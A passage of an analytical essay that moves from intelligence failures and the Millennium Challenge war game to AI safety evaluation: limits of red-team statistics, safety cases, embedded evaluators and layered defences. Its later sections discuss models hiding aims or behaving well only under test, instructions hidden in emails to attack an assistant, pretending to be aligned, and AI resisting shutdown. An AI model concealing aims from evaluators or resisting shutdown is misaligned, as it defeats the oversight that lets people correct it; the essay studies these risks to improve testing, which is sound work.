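Sincere dissenters did no better that month. On 19 September Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence, issued a dossier warning that Hamas was training for a large invasion. One of the unit's non-commissioned officers, known publicly as V, then emailed several officers. She advised them to start planning how to deal with an attack, because intelligence would probably not have time to prevent one. Fabian reports in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* that Amidror, the division's intelligence officer, dismissed her warnings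 as "completely imaginary".

Amidror disputes this. In court papers described in Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, he says he ordered the search that found the Hamas exercise and arranged a discussion to test the division's assumptions. But he did not invite V, and he scheduled the discussion for after the autumn holidays, the last of which was the day Hamas attacked.

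In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024) put most of the blame on leaders who refused to consider what their analysts told them. They also fault military intelligence for stifling dissent, especially from women, and for not using formal methods that would have brought other views into its assessments. According to Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence*, officials now include humility and a willingness to listen to junior soldiers among the aims of a reform. But the concrete changes the article lists, such as doubling the number of intelligence officers in each battalion, would not give a junior analyst a way to bypass a superior who disagrees.

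### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a three-week exercise called Millennium Challenge to test new ways of fighting. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people and combined live forces with computer simulations. The American side, Blue, faced a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, Red.

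Blue expected to learn Red's plans by listening to its communications, but Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and signalled to aircraft with lights. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he concluded that an attack was coming and struck first with cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats. By the usual count he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within minutes, a loss that would have killed thousands of sailors in a real war.

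The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They then made Van Riper leave air-defence equipment where Blue could destroy it and barred him from firing on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He stepped down as Red's commander and later complained that the organisers had scripted the result.

General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart. He argued that thousands of people would have had nothing to do for almost two weeks if the fleet had stayed sunk, and that reviving it allowed many more days of experiments. The organisers also had live paratroops and marines for only a short time and wanted them to practise their landings. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, the command's deputy head, denied that anyone had rigged the exercise. Others have argued that the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to the shore and underrated their defences, in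 which case Van Riper's success was partly due to flaws in the software.

Pace's argument justifies the restart, because the fleet only had to sink once to provide the lesson and the troops still needed their training. It does not justify treating the later result as a test of the new concepts. In its final report, the command acknowledged that the organisers had constrained Red so much that the ending was scripted and a Blue victory was certain. The organisers could have kept the landings as a training event and rerun the opening with the ships' positions corrected and Red still free. Rerunning the opening would also have shown how much of Van Riper's success came from the software. In its war game before the 1940 campaign, the German staff had let the enemy side make its own decisions.

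### Experiments on dissent and structured analysis

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an assigned dissenter has the same effect as a sincere one. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), they compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which one member played devil's advocate. People who heard the devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role.

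Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or one person preferred another, and told some of the groups to use a devil's advocate. The groups then chose which further articles to read. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop them from choosing mainly articles that supported their preference.

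Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement, but they liked working together less. A sensible organisation would therefore look for someone who already disagrees and appoint a devil's advocate only if it finds nobody. Nemeth's dissenters, however, were the equals of the people they addressed, whereas V was a non-commissioned officer writing to a lieutenant-colonel, and her sincerity did not make up for her lower rank.

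Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this technique or not on a problem whose correct probabilities were known. The analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

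In a related study, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts without the technique were slightly more accurate than those who used it. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped far more, cutting the average error by 61%. These results weaken Hanauer and Connell's case for structured techniques, at least for this one. But the experiments supplied the list of hypotheses, and averaging cannot add an explanation missing from the list.

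The evidence for pre-mortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein has claimed that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In the 1989 experiments he relied on, researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not check which were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident, but the study did not test whether they had found the plan's real faults.

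War games have some support from experiments on role-play. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by putting themselves in the other side's place. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and novices 33%, compared with 28% expected from guessing. When groups of novices instead acted out the roles and responded to one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. The large gap suggests that planners learn more from playing against someone who responds than from imagining an opponent, although the study covered only nine conflicts and Green and Armstrong had long promoted role-play.

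### What a passed AI test proves

Suppose a red team tries n independent attacks on an AI system and none succeeds. If each attack really has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the bound after 520 clean trials is 0.57%, or about one success in 174 attempts.

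| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 trials find none | Trials needed to cut that chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend testing. A run of 520 trials with no harmful answers shifts the odds by about 14 to 1 towards a model giving harmful answers 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, but by only 1.3 to 1 towards 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A test of ordinary size can therefore support a claim about common failures but provides almost no evidence about rare ones, which may include the most catastrophic.

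The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar requests. If the requests come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, then 520 requests carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. A tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

That single trial can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign shifts the odds by 9 to 1 towards safety. Shifting the odds that far with fixed requests would take about 4,400 of them, all handled safely, when the question is whether a model fails on 0.1% or 0.05% of requests. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would not change the odds. Testers should therefore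 try their method on a model they know to be unsafe, and, if they can, on one they believe to be safe, before they treat a failure as evidence of safety. Kaur finds that developers often have suitable unsafe models but almost never report the results of testing their method on them.

None of these calculations covers attacks the red team did not sample. Suppose 3,000 typed attacks on an office assistant all fail, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate of typed attacks. Nobody has tested instructions hidden in emails, which work half the time. If one attack in ten comes by email, the overall success rate could be about 5%. Once attackers learn that email works, they will all use it, and the rate will rise to 50% even though the 0.1% bound still holds for typed attacks.

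Some evidence suggests that tests cover a narrow range of requests. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the tests differ from real attacks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) says that a model's answers also change with the interface and with whether it can search the web. Passing a test run through a programming interface is therefore weak evidence about the product customers use.

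### Properties that a model can hide

More trials do not help if the model behaves well only during tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that conceals an aim under test leaves the same record as a model that has no such aim. If both are certain to pass, testers cannot tell them apart however many trials they run. In practice, a test could catch a model that conceals its aim imperfectly, but a clean result does not show whether the aim is absent or well concealed.

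Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and concluded that governance increasingly calls for evidence that a model has no dangerous hidden properties. But outside evaluators can mostly observe only what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats two groups differently. To check for hidden aims, they want evaluators to examine the model's internal activity as well. They cite research in which linear probes, simple detectors trained on that activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

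A detector trained on known deception may miss a different kind, which would repeat the original problem inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest argument against their proposal. They would combine three kinds of internal evidence, set the pass marks beforehand, and publish the result even if the evaluators could not reproduce the developer's findings.

### A checklist of objections

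Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine a case for the claim that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They warn that a developer who builds such a case is arguing towards a conclusion it wants, and they supply a checklist of objections to look for. Several concern the threat model directly:

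- Did the testers design an evaluation on the assumption that the model lacks the ability in question?
- Does the case consider insiders, organised criminals, and attackers with little skill but plenty of persistence?
- Does it include at least one route that nobody discusses in the published literature?
- Could a fault in a connected system make this one unsafe?

Barrett and colleagues want the team to look for objections to its own case, partly through pre-mortems, then hand the case to challengers elsewhere in the company and finally to outsiders. They compare developers and challengers to opposing lawyers, whose biases largely cancel out. Nemeth's experiments give reason to doubt that this happens when the challengers are only playing a part. Courts also have a judge or jury with no stake in the verdict, whereas the executive who decides on a release usually wants to release. The outsiders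 are therefore the most valuable part of the scheme. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

They also calculated that, to be 95% confident in a small part of the case with seven components, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This assumes that the components are independent and that the argument depends on all of them. With separate lines of argument for the same conclusion, each component could be less certain. But 99.3% confidence is hard to justify for a component that is a judgement about what attackers will do next year.

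### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who receives a finished model can test it only against the dangers someone has already listed. Working inside the company lets an evaluator question that list, see early warnings and learn which tests the developer decided not to run. The METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack arrived only after it was over. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the June alert in time to object when staff let the test continue.

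Access alone would not have been enough, as the Israeli unit had access to everyone who mattered. Embedded evaluators would need the freedom to choose their own questions and publish disagreements without the company's consent, and their jobs would have to be safe after an unwelcome report. Someone would also have to answer their objections before a test or release went ahead. Without these protections, they would be like the Israeli colonel whose promotion depended on the man he criticised. They would also need to see inside the models, since Seth and Sankarapu describe agreements from 2024 and 2025 that mostly gave access only to the models' behaviour.

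The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that rejects its auditor's conclusions risks its reputation but no legal penalty. The pledges will have proved useful when an evaluator's objection stops a test or delays a release that the company wanted.

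### Hedging against what nobody found

These methods will miss some wrong assumptions, so a defender also needs protection that does not depend on predicting the attack correctly. Examples include a mobile reserve and general detection, such as the ordinary network monitoring that alerted AISI to its agents' attacks. Fast recovery also helps, because a company that can replace its passwords and restore its data in a day will lose less however an intruder got in.

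These hedges also depend on assumptions. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on monitoring to catch unknown dangers must be confident of recognising dangers it cannot describe. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and carry on. Resilience works for stolen passwords but not for an epidemic.

Defence in depth uses several layers of protection, one behind another. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but they can fail together up to 10% of the time if both depend on the same wrong assumption. The middle column of the table shows a case in between, with a 5% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and every layer fails. Otherwise the layers fail independently, at a rate that keeps each layer's overall failure rate at 10%.

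| Layers | Independent failures | 5% chance of a shared wrong assumption | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

A third layer of the same kind adds almost no protection in the middle column. The defender would gain far more from checking the shared assumption, or from adding a layer that does not depend on it, even if that layer is less reliable.

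Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this problem affects methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on another AI system's ratings, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. By their assessment, five conditions threaten all three:

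- The model's abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

A developer who used all three would have fewer than three independent layers. Other combinations, such as AI debate and representation engineering, overlap less. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers adjust the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. These two share only the last of the five conditions in Dung and Mai's table.

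Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than experiments. A mark against a method in their table means a real chance of failure, not a certainty, so the table can't supply the percentages needed for the arithmetic. The table is also inconsistent with their text in places. For example, it doesn't mark iterated amplification as prone to deception or collusion between systems, but they write that it may be prone to both. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading commercial model, so the pair of methods that looks best in the comparison may not be available.

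Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a form of training that makes resistance less likely. Like reserve troops, these methods are more useful the sooner they can be deployed. If developers have never tried a method on a large model, the problem might become serious before the method is ready.
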